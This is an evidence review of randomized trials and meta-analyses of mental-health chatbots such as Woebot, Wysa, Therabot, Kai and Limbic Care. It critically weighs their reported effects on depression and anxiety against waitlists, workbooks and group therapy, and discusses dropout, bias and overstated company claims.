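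A randomized trial in London's National Health Service (NHS) avoided the problem of self-selected groups. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (2026) tested Wysa over 12 weeks among patients waiting for talking therapy. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. This is the most realistic test of the three products, but it was small. Only 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part, and the researchers randomized 76 and lost track of 30 of those. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because so few people remained and their scores varied so much. Patients liked having accessible support, but the chatbot's limitations put some off.

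### Later Woebot trials

Woebot's maker, later called Woebot Health, adapted the program for people with alcohol and drug problems. In *A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent*, Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021) assigned 180 US adults to this version or a waitlist for eight weeks, and 84% completed the final survey. The main outcome was "substance use occasions" in the past month, the total of the days on which a person used each of ten substances, so a day with both alcohol and cannabis counted as two.

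Substance use fell by 9.1 occasions in the Woebot group and 3.3 in the waitlist group, a statistically significant difference. Woebot Health announced the result under the title *New RCT Shows Woebot Reduced Problematic Substance Use Occasions By One Third*. Use in the Woebot group did fall by about a third, from a starting average of 28 occasions, but the difference from the waitlist group was 5.8 occasions, or about a fifth of the starting average. The groups did not differ significantly on cravings or on problems caused by substance use. Depression scores fell by 1.6 points in the Woebot group and 1.7 in the waitlist group. Woebot Health credits federal grants from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and four of the paper's nine authors worked for the company.

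The largest trial of Woebot among new mothers was published in October 2026, although recruitment had ended in January 2024. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) compared eight weeks of Woebot with a waitlist among 267 women who had given birth in the previous three months. Some of the researchers worked for Woebot Health. They had planned to recruit 450 women, but the sponsor stopped enrollment early, saying it wanted results sooner and the trial had met its diversity target.

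Only 97 of the women had at least mild depression at the start. Among them, scores on an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 improved by 0.7 points with Woebot and did not change on the waitlist (d = 0.16, not significant). Nine women in each group improved by four points or more. After adjustment for differences between the groups, Woebot's estimated benefit was 1 point, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points better to 0.7 points worse, so a useful effect is still possible. Anxiety hardly differed. Stress was 1.6 points lower with Woebot on a 40-point scale, but this was one of several exploratory measures.

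One explanation is that the women didn't use Woebot enough. Half of them used it on nine or fewer of the 56 days. Among those who used it regularly and completed the questionnaires on time, the effect on depression was larger (d = 0.57), though still not statistically significant. That analysis has the same weakness as the Wysa user study, because women who kept using the app may have differed from those who stopped.

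The women's depression barely improved, but their bond with Woebot grew. Their median score on a therapeutic alliance questionnaire rose from 42 to 48 out of 60. This is some evidence that people can feel close to a program that does little to treat them.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Length | No final score | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 70 students | E-book | 2 weeks | 17% | d = 0.44 |
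| Fulmer and colleagues | 75 students | E-book | 2 or 4 weeks | 1% | d = 0.68 in the two-week group |
| Inkster and colleagues | 129 app users | Low users, not randomized | At least 2 weeks | Excluded | d of about 0.35 to 0.47 |
| Prochaska and colleagues | 180 adults with substance problems | Waitlist | 8 weeks | 16% | No significant difference |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 97 new mothers with symptoms, of 267 | Waitlist | 8 weeks | 14% | d = 0.16, not significant |
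| *Real-World Testing* | 76 NHS patients | Patients without Wysa | 12 weeks | 39% | Almost identical change |

### Chatbots against other kinds of help

None of the trials in the table gave the comparison group the same CBT exercises in a workbook or on a website, so they can't show whether a chatbot is better than simple self-help. A later trial of Woebot for substance use came a little closer to that comparison. CED Clinic's *A relational agent for treating substance use in adults*, a summary on a medical practice's website, reports that people using Woebot cut down significantly more than people who were emailed educational material. The researchers recruited 258 adults and included 202 in the analysis. But the emailed material contained no CBT, according to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Anchor Study*, which lists Woebot Health as the sponsor. The result therefore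 suggests that Woebot is better than information alone, but doesn't show that the conversation adds anything to the exercises.

One four-week trial also compared Woebot with a CBT group led by a clinician. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (2025), a review, describes Woebot as "noninferior" in that trial, which normally means that any shortfall is smaller than a margin the researchers set in advance. The review found no effect size or significance test for the trial, so the trial is weak evidence that Woebot can replace a therapist.

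### Severe illness and lasting benefit

Several trials excluded the people at greatest risk. The substance use trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a history of severe medical problems from alcohol or drugs. The postpartum trial excluded women with a history of bipolar or psychotic disorders, or with suicidal thoughts in the past year. These are sensible precautions for an automated program, but they mean the results don't apply to such patients. Nearly half of the students in the 2017 Woebot trial did have depression scores in the moderately severe or severe range, but the trial was too short and too small to establish that Woebot can treat severe depression.

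Depression often returns, so a treatment's value also depends on whether its effects last. Neither student trial followed participants after the chatbot period ended. The postpartum trial continued for another eight weeks, but the waitlist group could use Woebot by then, so there was no longer an untreated group for comparison. Most of the difference in stress between the groups had disappeared by the end, mainly because the waitlist group's scores fell. Woebot may have helped them too, or they might have felt less stressed by then anyway.

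## What have trials of generative chatbots found?

Researchers published the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot in March 2025. It tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, and found a larger effect on depression than any of the Woebot trials had. Later trials have compared generative chatbots with workbooks, ChatGPT, group therapy or no treatment, and the results have depended heavily on which comparison was used.

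### Building Therabot

Therabot's developers needed three attempts to find suitable training data. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began the work in 2019, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Jacobson has described the two failures in interviews. The developers trained the first model on mental health conversations from the internet, where people mostly write about how bad they feel. When a user mentioned being depressed, the model tended to reply that it was depressed too. They trained the second on transcripts of therapy sessions, and it picked up the therapists' "mm-hmms" and "go ons", along with clichés such as tracing a problem back to the user's mother.

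For the third attempt, the team consulted psychologists and psychiatrists and wrote its own training dialogues, which showed the model how a therapist using CBT and other well-tested methods would respond. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives the example of an anxious user who says they feel nervous and overwhelmed. Therabot might answer, "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way." Jacobson told Dartmouth that more than 90% of the replies from earlier versions had been consistent with good therapeutic practice, which persuaded the team to go ahead with a trial.

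The researchers added two safeguards. When a classifier detected signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, the app showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. Staff also read the conversations during the trial and could contact a participant if something went wrong, although they saw each reply only after the user had. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a clinical team, and an app with the same model but no staff might do worse. Heinz said that no generative chatbot was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

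### The Therabot trial and the 51% figure

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues studied 210 US adults who had significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users to talk for the first four weeks. The prompts then stopped, but users could still start conversations for another four weeks. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group had no other treatment at the time.

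Dartmouth announced that people with depression had "a 51% average reduction in symptoms", and news reports often repeat the number. It describes only the people who used Therabot. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, gives the results for both groups:

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
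| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

If a fall of 7.93 points is 51%, the Therabot group must have started at about 15.5. Random assignment should have given the waitlist group, which had no chatbot, a similar starting score, so its fall of 4.22 points was about 27%. Slightly more than half of the improvement among Therabot's users would probably have happened without it. The best estimate of Therabot's effect is a fall of 3.7 points, or about 24% of the starting score. The 31% fall in anxiety and the 19% fall in concerns about weight and body image, which Dartmouth also reports, need the same correction.

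An extra 3.7 points is still a good result. The paper reports an effect size of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, but changes in individual scores varied by about 6 points, and dividing 3.7 by 6 gives an effect size of about 0.6.

Jacobson told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". No one in the trial saw a therapist, so that comparison relies on studies of other patients. Therabot's users rated their bond with it, known as the therapeutic alliance, about as highly as patients usually rate a bond with a human therapist, but this comparison also relies on other studies. Users often started conversations themselves, including in the middle of the night. They spent about six hours with the chatbot on average, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions, and some of the benefit may have come from that attention alone.

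The researchers said larger trials were needed. VTDigger described Heinz as still testing the idea in August 2026, but no results from a larger Therabot trial appear to have been published.

### Six months of access in Mexico

A much larger trial of a different app shows how long such gains might last. For *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women through Facebook and Instagram. The women were 18 to 50 years old, had at least mild distress and did not have high household incomes. Half got free access to Mindsurf, a commercial CBT app, and the other half waited six months for it. The Agency Fund, a philanthropic organization, funded the trial, and the researchers declared no financial ties.

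Mindsurf is almost certainly generative. Its chatbot can hold unstructured conversations, and Angelucci and colleagues discuss the risks of large language models when they check whether the app harmed anyone. The app also has a mood diary, audio exercises and self-assessments, which the chatbot directs people to. The trial tested the app as a whole, so it can't show how much the conversations contributed.

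Over six months, access to the app improved a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being by 0.29 standard deviations. Scores on an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 were about 1.5 points lower with the app than without it. Half of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it. Severe depression and severe anxiety were also less common with the app, which makes it somewhat less likely that the app helped most users but made a few much worse. These figures include the 13% of women who never downloaded the app, so the effect on users was probably a little larger.

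The women without access to the chatbot knew that others had it, and nearly all the outcomes were self-reported. Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis to test whether they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This did not increase the effect, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain it. The women with access may still have felt better partly because they expected to.

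The app also seems to have led some women to seek human help. Those with access were 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist or psychiatrist in the past month, an increase of about 5 percentage points. That increase was too small to explain most of the improvement in symptoms. But it counts against the worry that people will use a chatbot instead of therapy, at least among women like those in the trial, who had shown an interest in digital support and 31% of whom had seen a therapist in the previous year.

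This effect is modest, but it could be worth the money because Mindsurf costs about $1 per user per month when an institution buys it at scale.

### The same exercises in a workbook

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared the same CBT exercises with and without a conversation, which the trials of scripted chatbots had not done. The researchers recruited 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For six weeks, 322 had Limbic Care, a generative CBT app, and 218 had a digital workbook. Both covered the same lessons and exercises in the same order, and participants chose a course on worry, low mood or sleep.

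Limbic Care uses classifiers to check what the user writes and what its language model replies. If someone asks for specific therapeutic information, the software retrieves approved material instead of relying on the model to generate it. Users can chat freely, work through an exercise in conversation or take a "guided session", in which the app helps them explore a problem and recommends an exercise. The workbook had text, pictures and blank boxes.

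| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.46 | 3.13 |

People used the app far more than the workbook. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because a tenth of the workbook group printed the workbook and the researchers couldn't track use of the paper copies. Payment can't explain the difference, since participants earned money for answering surveys, not for using the materials.

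Both groups' symptoms improved by about the same amount. Anxiety fell more in the workbook group, but the difference was not significant, and that group had started about a point higher. The trial was large enough to be informative, unlike many that find no difference. The confidence intervals for the weekly rates of change imply that any average difference after six weeks was less than a point on either scale.

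The workbook and the app may have been equally helpful, in which case 16 minutes of reading did as much as an hour of conversation. Or neither may have done much, and the scores fell through regression to the mean. McFadyen and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because both groups improved by more than waitlist groups typically do. But depression scores in Therabot's waitlist group fell by 2.63 points in only four weeks, almost exactly as much as in the Limbic trial. This comparison is rough, because Therabot's waitlist group was more depressed at the start and had further to fall. The Limbic trial had no third group that got nothing, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

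The researchers had developed Limbic Care, and therapists at the company wrote the workbook. A company could make its app look better by writing a poor workbook, so the lack of a difference is more convincing.

Participants who chose the guided sessions improved more in anxiety and daily functioning than other app users. McFadyen and colleagues present this as a lead for future research, because the people who chose the sessions may have been more motivated. Testing whether the sessions caused the greater improvement would require randomly assigning people to versions of the app with and without them.

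### A therapy chatbot and ChatGPT

Limbic's comparison group received CBT without the conversation. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared ChatMind, a purpose-built generative chatbot, with no treatment and with ordinary ChatGPT, which can hold a conversation but lacks most of the therapeutic design. ChatMind uses solution-focused brief therapy, which spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps the client find a small step that would improve things. In each session, the chatbot asks about the problem and what the user hopes for, then guides them toward such a step.

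The researchers recruited 185 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and included 147 of them in the analysis: 44 who used ChatMind, 60 who used ChatGPT and 43 who used no chatbot. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks. The ChatGPT group used a version based on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much more capable models. The researchers told this group to talk for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, as if ChatGPT were a therapy chatbot.

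Compared with no treatment, depression scores fell by an extra 2.7 points with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.5 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest change that matters to patients. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression questionnaire. The two chatbots differed by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, so the trial was too small to rule out a benefit from therapeutic design.

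Even the advantage over no treatment is uncertain. The researchers had planned to use one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach. After they corrected for testing several outcomes, ChatMind's effect on depression was just significant (P = .046, with a threshold of .05). A two-sided test with the same correction would have given a P value of about .09, which is not significant.

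Many participants also dropped out, though the paper gives two different counts. In the text, 37% did not complete the final survey, while a table lists 52% as dropouts, including two-thirds of the ChatMind group. Only 39% of that group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The promotional code required for ChatMind may have put people off, and some may have found its fixed format repetitive.

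The lead researchers work at Palacký University in the Czech Republic, but ChatMind's parent company helped recruit participants, some of them through VOS, a well-being app it owns. Every participant received access to ChatMind as a reward. Participants may therefore have expected a lot from AI. Their average attitude toward it at the start was 3.05 on a scale where 4 meant enthusiastic.

### A chatbot and group therapy

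The most demanding trial so far compared a chatbot with therapy led by a psychologist. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) reports on 995 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, a third used a chatbot called Kai, a third attended in-person group therapy and a third were on a waitlist.

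Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines generated conversation with structured exercises, morning prompts and evening reflections. It draws on CBT and several related therapies. Kai also had human oversight, with licensed clinicians reviewing messages that its software flagged as high-risk. The therapy groups met weekly for 90 minutes with a licensed clinical psychologist and covered much of the same material.

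After 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.2 points lower with Kai than with either group therapy or the waitlist. Depression was 2.0 points lower than on the waitlist. A second paper, apparently from the same trial, gives the average scores behind these differences. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, report them for 977 students:

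| Average anxiety score (GAD-7) | Start | After 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Waitlist | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Kai's users improved by less than a point, and more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other two groups becoming more anxious. The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, which took place during the trial, may partly explain why they did. If so, the result suggests that a chatbot can keep anxiety from rising during a bad period, which is useful but different from treating an anxiety disorder.

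Kai also did better than group therapy on anxiety, but this form of group therapy had no apparent effect on anxiety. The groups had about 20 members, more than most therapy groups, so each student had little time to talk about their own problems. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, so poor attendance is unlikely to explain the result. Group therapy did better than the waitlist on depression, and Kai's advantage over group therapy was only 0.65 points, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Neither treatment made a difference to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

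Some details call for caution. One paper says 995 students were randomized, and the other says 977. The second paper calls the trial preregistered, but its registration is dated 12 May 2025, after data collection began on 10 April. Among waitlisted students who started with an anxiety score of 10 or more, only 7% had dropped below 10 after 12 weeks, which is surprisingly few given regression to the mean. Of the waitlisted students with high scores on the trial's post-traumatic stress scale, 54% fell below its cutoff.

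The anxiety difference lasted for three months after the treatment ended, but more than a third of the students did not complete the three-month survey. An assistant without ties to Kai.AI, the company behind the chatbot, carried out the random assignment. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that no serious adverse events occurred. Four students using Kai and five in group therapy had brief increases in distress.

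### A year with a maternal health chatbot

The longest of these trials found no benefit. Its 400 participants were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and most belonged to racial or ethnic minority groups. Half had access to Rosie, a generative chatbot for maternal health. The other half joined a children's book club, which sent them a book each month and let them contact the study's staff.

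Gallagher reports that after 12 months, depression scores were 0.23 points better in the Rosie group, with a confidence interval from 1.05 points better to 0.59 worse. Anxiety scores were 0.10 points worse. Sleep, emergency visits and postpartum checkups did not differ significantly either. Nearly everyone in the Rosie group asked at least one question, but the researchers paid them 50 cents per question, up to $45.

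Most participants had very little depression or anxiety to treat. The median score at the start was 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7, both in the minimal range, so even an excellent therapy could hardly have lowered them. The Woebot trial with new mothers had a similar problem, but its researchers could look separately at the 97 women who had symptoms. Rosie also provided health information more than therapy. The Rosie trial is good evidence that giving such a chatbot to all new mothers will not noticeably improve their average mood, but it provides little evidence about using a therapeutic chatbot to treat postpartum depression.

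In one secondary result, participants who were pregnant when they joined reported 40% more pregnancy complications if they had Rosie. The researchers suggest several possible explanations, including that the chatbot made participants more aware of symptoms or that the difference was due to chance. The difference did not appear when they analyzed all the surveys over time.

### Does more use bring more benefit?

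Developers often cite hours of use as a sign that a chatbot works, and the Kai trial seems to support them, since students who sent more messages improved more in anxiety and depression. According to ReachMD, students who gave Kai higher ratings for therapeutic alliance (its warmth, empathy and professionalism) used it more, and greater use was associated with greater improvement. Lonely students wrote about twice as much as the least lonely ones, and their anxiety fell more.

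But the students chose how much to use Kai, as the Wysa users did, so this doesn't show that heavier use caused the improvement. The published time of 82 minutes a week is apparently an estimate from typing speed rather than a measurement, because it equals the average number of words that students wrote divided by 20. The times for the lonely and less lonely groups match the same calculation.

Two of the other trials changed how much people used an app by random assignment, which gives a much better test:

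- Limbic Care's users spent almost four times as long on their materials as people with the workbook, with no extra improvement. Within both groups, the heavier users did improve faster, just as in the Kai trial.
- Angelucci and colleagues randomly gave some women three months of Mindsurf and others six. The longer access raised total use by 39% and had no detectable further effect.

Use of Mindsurf also fell quickly. In the first week, 82% of the women with access used it, but 36% did in week eight and 10% in week 26. Total use averaged about four hours. The mental health of the women with access stayed better than that of the women without it, and the heaviest users were not the ones who gained most. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned a few habits early on, such as sleep routines and breathing exercises, and no longer needed the app to keep them up. Women with access did report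 doing more of these things.

The Rosie trial found the opposite pattern from Kai's, with heavier users scoring 1.6 points higher on anxiety than lighter users, presumably because worried parents ask more questions. That difference is weak evidence that Rosie causes anxiety, and the link between use and recovery among Kai's users is weak evidence that Kai helps, for the same reason.

A strong bond with a chatbot may therefore keep people using it without helping them get better. If most of the benefit comes in the first few weeks, a company that charges by the month has a reason to encourage use that its customers no longer need.

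### A study with no comparison group

Some of the best-known evidence for a commercial generative chatbot comes from a study with no comparison group. Ash is a purpose-built chatbot that its maker, Slingshot AI, offers as a wellness product. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression and Anxiety* (2025), Hull, Zhang and colleagues followed 305 adults who used it. Participants completed questionnaires every two weeks for six weeks and again at ten weeks. Their depression and anxiety scores fell and were still lower at ten weeks. They also reported less loneliness, and rated their alliance with Ash about as highly as patients rate one with a human therapist.

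This design can show that people who kept answering questionnaires felt better after ten weeks than when they started, but not that Ash "reduces" depression, as the title says, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared without it. The randomized trials show how much outcomes without a chatbot can vary. Depression fell by 4.2 points in eight weeks on the waitlist for Therabot, but rose by 1.0 point in twelve weeks on the waitlist for Kai. Judged only by the change from start to finish, Therabot's waitlist would look much more effective than Kai, whose users' depression fell by 0.9 points.

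Ash's users are more likely to resemble the people on Therabot's waitlist than those on Kai's, so some of their improvement probably had nothing to do with Ash. The study's results are compatible with a large benefit, a small one or none. Studies like this are useful for learning how people use a chatbot and finding problems to fix before a trial.

### Results by comparator and length

The trials all measured depression with the PHQ-9 or its eight-question version, so their results can be listed side by side without converting them to effect sizes. The last column gives the chatbot's advantage in points.

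| Chatbot | Compared with | Length | Extra fall in depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind | No treatment | 3 weeks | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT | No treatment | 3 weeks | 2.5 |
| Therabot | Waitlist | 8 weeks | 3.7 |
| Kai | Waitlist | 12 weeks | 2.0 |
| Mindsurf | Waitlist | 6 months | About 1.5 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2, not significant |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 6 weeks | 0.0, not significant |
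| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | 0.7, not significant after correction |
| Rosie | Book club | 12 months | 0.2, not significant |

Chatbots outperformed no treatment or a waitlist by at least 1.5 points in every comparison, but their advantage over anything else was always below 1 point. Kai and ChatMind were compared both ways, which makes the contrast more convincing because the chatbots and users were the same. The most likely explanation is that other sources can also give a mildly or moderately depressed person much of what a chatbot offers, such as structured exercises, a regular time to think about their problems and the sense of doing something about them. The main exception is Kai's effect on anxiety, which was measured against group therapy that did no better than a waitlist.

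The advantage over no treatment also looks smaller in the longer trials, but this may be due more to who took part than to the length of the trials. Therabot's users started with average scores in the moderately severe range and Kai's in the mild range, and people with worse symptoms have more room to improve. The Mexican trial provides better evidence on duration because it surveyed the same women repeatedly. The effect on depression there hardly faded, going from 0.31 standard deviations after one month to 0.27 after six. Rosie's year-long trial found no early benefit, so it adds little evidence about whether benefits last.

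A chatbot can be the better choice even if its results only equal a workbook's, provided people are more willing to use it. By the sixth week, few people given Limbic's workbook were still opening it, and average use had fallen to half a minute, compared with five minutes for the app. That difference might begin to affect symptoms over several months, but the trial stopped at six weeks. None of these trials compared a generative chatbot with individual therapy, and none compared one with a good workbook, rather than a waitlist, in people as depressed as Therabot's users.

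## How far can the trial results be trusted?

A single trial can mislead by chance, so reviewers combine trials in a meta-analysis, which averages their effect sizes and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Reviewers have published at least ten meta-analyses of therapeutic chatbots since 2023. Most find a small to moderate benefit for depression and a smaller or uncertain one for anxiety. Pooling reduces the role of chance, but the average will still be too high if most trials overstate the benefit for the same reason.

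### Pooled results

The early reviews mainly covered scripted chatbots. In 2023, Li and colleagues found an average effect of 0.64 on depression and no significant effect on anxiety. A year later, Zhong and colleagues pooled 18 trials with 3,477 participants and found a much smaller effect on depression. Their comparison groups ranged from waitlists to books and virtual-reality therapy, according to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews.

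The broadest recent analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, March 2026), covered 39 trials, 31 of them with scripted chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) was limited to CBT chatbots and adults with at least mild symptoms. Two smaller reviews from 2026 are *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*.

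Two reviews cover generative chatbots. The first is *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The second appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, and *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarized it on 30 November. In the table, positive numbers favor the chatbot, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

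| Review | Chatbots | Trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Mostly scripted | 18 | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generative | 14 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| Sohn and colleagues | Both | 39 | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Gong and colleagues | CBT | 29 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
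| *Therapeutic Interaction Features* | Both | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not pooled |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | CBT | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Review summarized by Yesil | Generative | 20 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, an effect size of 0.21 is about 1 point on the scale and 0.31 is about 1.5 points. Even the 0.21 estimate is uncertain. When the reviewers recalculated its confidence interval with a more cautious method, it ran from −0.04 to 0.46, which includes zero.

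Older mental health apps are a useful baseline for chatbots, as APsA's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* argues. In 2024, Linardon and colleagues pooled 176 trials of such apps and found effect sizes of 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety. Sohn and colleagues found almost the same effect sizes for chatbots.

### Why the averages differ

Some of the spread comes from how the effect sizes were calculated. Gong and colleagues compared how much each group's scores changed. Where a paper didn't report the standard deviation of the changes, they assumed a correlation of 0.85 between starting and final depression scores. With a correlation that high, the standard deviation of the changes is only √(2 × (1 − 0.85)), or about 0.55, times that of the scores. If the reviewers divided by this smaller number, as their description suggests, the same benefit in points gives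 an effect size about 1.8 times as large. In that case, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, as is usual, would reduce their effect size from 0.55 to about 0.30, in line with Sohn and colleagues.

*Therapeutic Interaction Features* probably contains an error. Reviewers measure disagreement between trials with I², the share of the variation in results that chance can't explain. When this review left out the 2017 Woebot trial, I² fell from 87% to 60%. But that trial reported an effect of 0.44, very close to the review's average of 0.46, so leaving it out should hardly have changed I². The reviewers may have entered a much larger effect for it, for instance by mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation.

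Many of the 14 trials in Zhang and colleagues' review didn't test therapy. Two measured students' anxiety after they practiced speaking English with a chatbot, two had ChatGPT explain surgery or anesthesia to patients, and another consisted of a 20-minute chat with Replika. Across all outcomes, the average effect was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The review reports 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes in its list of trials add up to 2,375, so it presumably counted people once for each outcome. It also reports that "social-oriented" chatbots did much better than "task-oriented" ones (0.77 against 0.01). The task-oriented group probably includes the chatbots used for English practice and for explaining surgery, so the difference is poor evidence that a friendly chatbot treats depression better than one that teaches CBT.

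Even a sound average would be a poor predictor of how well a particular product works. A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would fall. This interval is −0.13 to 1.23 for Gong and colleagues' depression result and −0.85 to 1.67 for Zhang and colleagues' overall result. The second interval ranges from serious harm to a very large benefit.

### Waitlists

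Chatbots appear more effective when compared with a waitlist than with other help. Being on a waitlist may even keep people from improving, since someone who expects an app in eight weeks has a reason not to look for help elsewhere. The best estimates of the difference come from the Kai and ChatMind trials, which compared one chatbot with both a waitlist and other help. The benefit for depression was at least two-thirds smaller when the comparison group also got help.

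The large meta-analyses don't show this pattern. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between types of control group, and Gong and colleagues found a slightly larger effect on depression against active controls (0.60) than passive ones (0.49). But Gong and colleagues counted usual care as "active", even though some patients in usual care receive very little treatment. Trials with different controls also differ in their participants, chatbots and length, so comparisons within one trial deserve more weight.

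*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, separated the controls more carefully. In three trials, chatbots had an effect of 0.41 on depression compared with little or no help. Two other trials compared MYLO, a problem-solving chatbot, with a version of ELIZA. Their average effect was −0.17, slightly in ELIZA's favor, but the confidence interval included a large advantage for either program.

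### Participants who know their group

Participants in a chatbot trial know whether they are using the chatbot. People who hoped for the chatbot and got it may rate themselves as better, and those who missed out may rate themselves as worse. Both reactions directly inflate the measured benefit, because participants usually score their own symptoms. This is the main reason Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias. The November review rated 14 of its 20 trials as high risk and only two as low risk.

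These ratings describe how easily bias could have entered a trial, not how much did. Gong and colleagues found the largest effect on depression, 0.78, in the four trials with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.59 in the high-risk trials. In the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, telling some women the hypothesis didn't increase the effect. These results give little direct sign that bias greatly distorted the findings, but four trials are too few to rule that out. Sohn and colleagues recommend that clinicians rate the symptoms. If those clinicians didn't know who had used the chatbot, this would remove some of the risk of bias.

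### Dropout

On average, 22% of participants dropped out of the trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, and 16 of the 29 trials analyzed only those who finished. This usually makes the chatbot look more effective than it is, because people who get nothing from an app tend to stop using it. Suppose 100 people get a chatbot. The 78 who finish improve by an average of 4 points and the 22 who leave improve by only 1, so the average for all 100 is 3.3. If everyone on the waitlist stays and improves by 2 points, the chatbot's real benefit is 1.3 points, but an analysis of finishers would put it at 2.0.

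Dropout can also bias results in the opposite direction, if people leave because they have recovered. The bias is hardest to judge when one group loses many more people than the other. Zhang and colleagues accept a gap in dropout rates of up to 15 percentage points and name two trials that exceeded it, with gaps of 34 and 24 points. The first Woebot trial, with a gap of 22 points, would also exceed this limit.

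### Who takes part

Many trials recruit volunteers online. Kuta and colleagues, for example, used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to join. These volunteers are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the average patient, so the results likely overstate how well the same app would work if a clinic gave it to everyone. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but only 99 of the 625 London patients invited to try Wysa agreed to take part.

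Trials that recruit healthy volunteers tend to find smaller effects, because these people have few symptoms to reduce. Sohn and colleagues found an average effect size for depression of 0.07 in nonclinical samples, 0.34 in people with some symptoms and 0.64 in clinical samples. They caution that regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, but that seems unlikely because the comparison group's scores in a randomized trial should move toward the average just as much.

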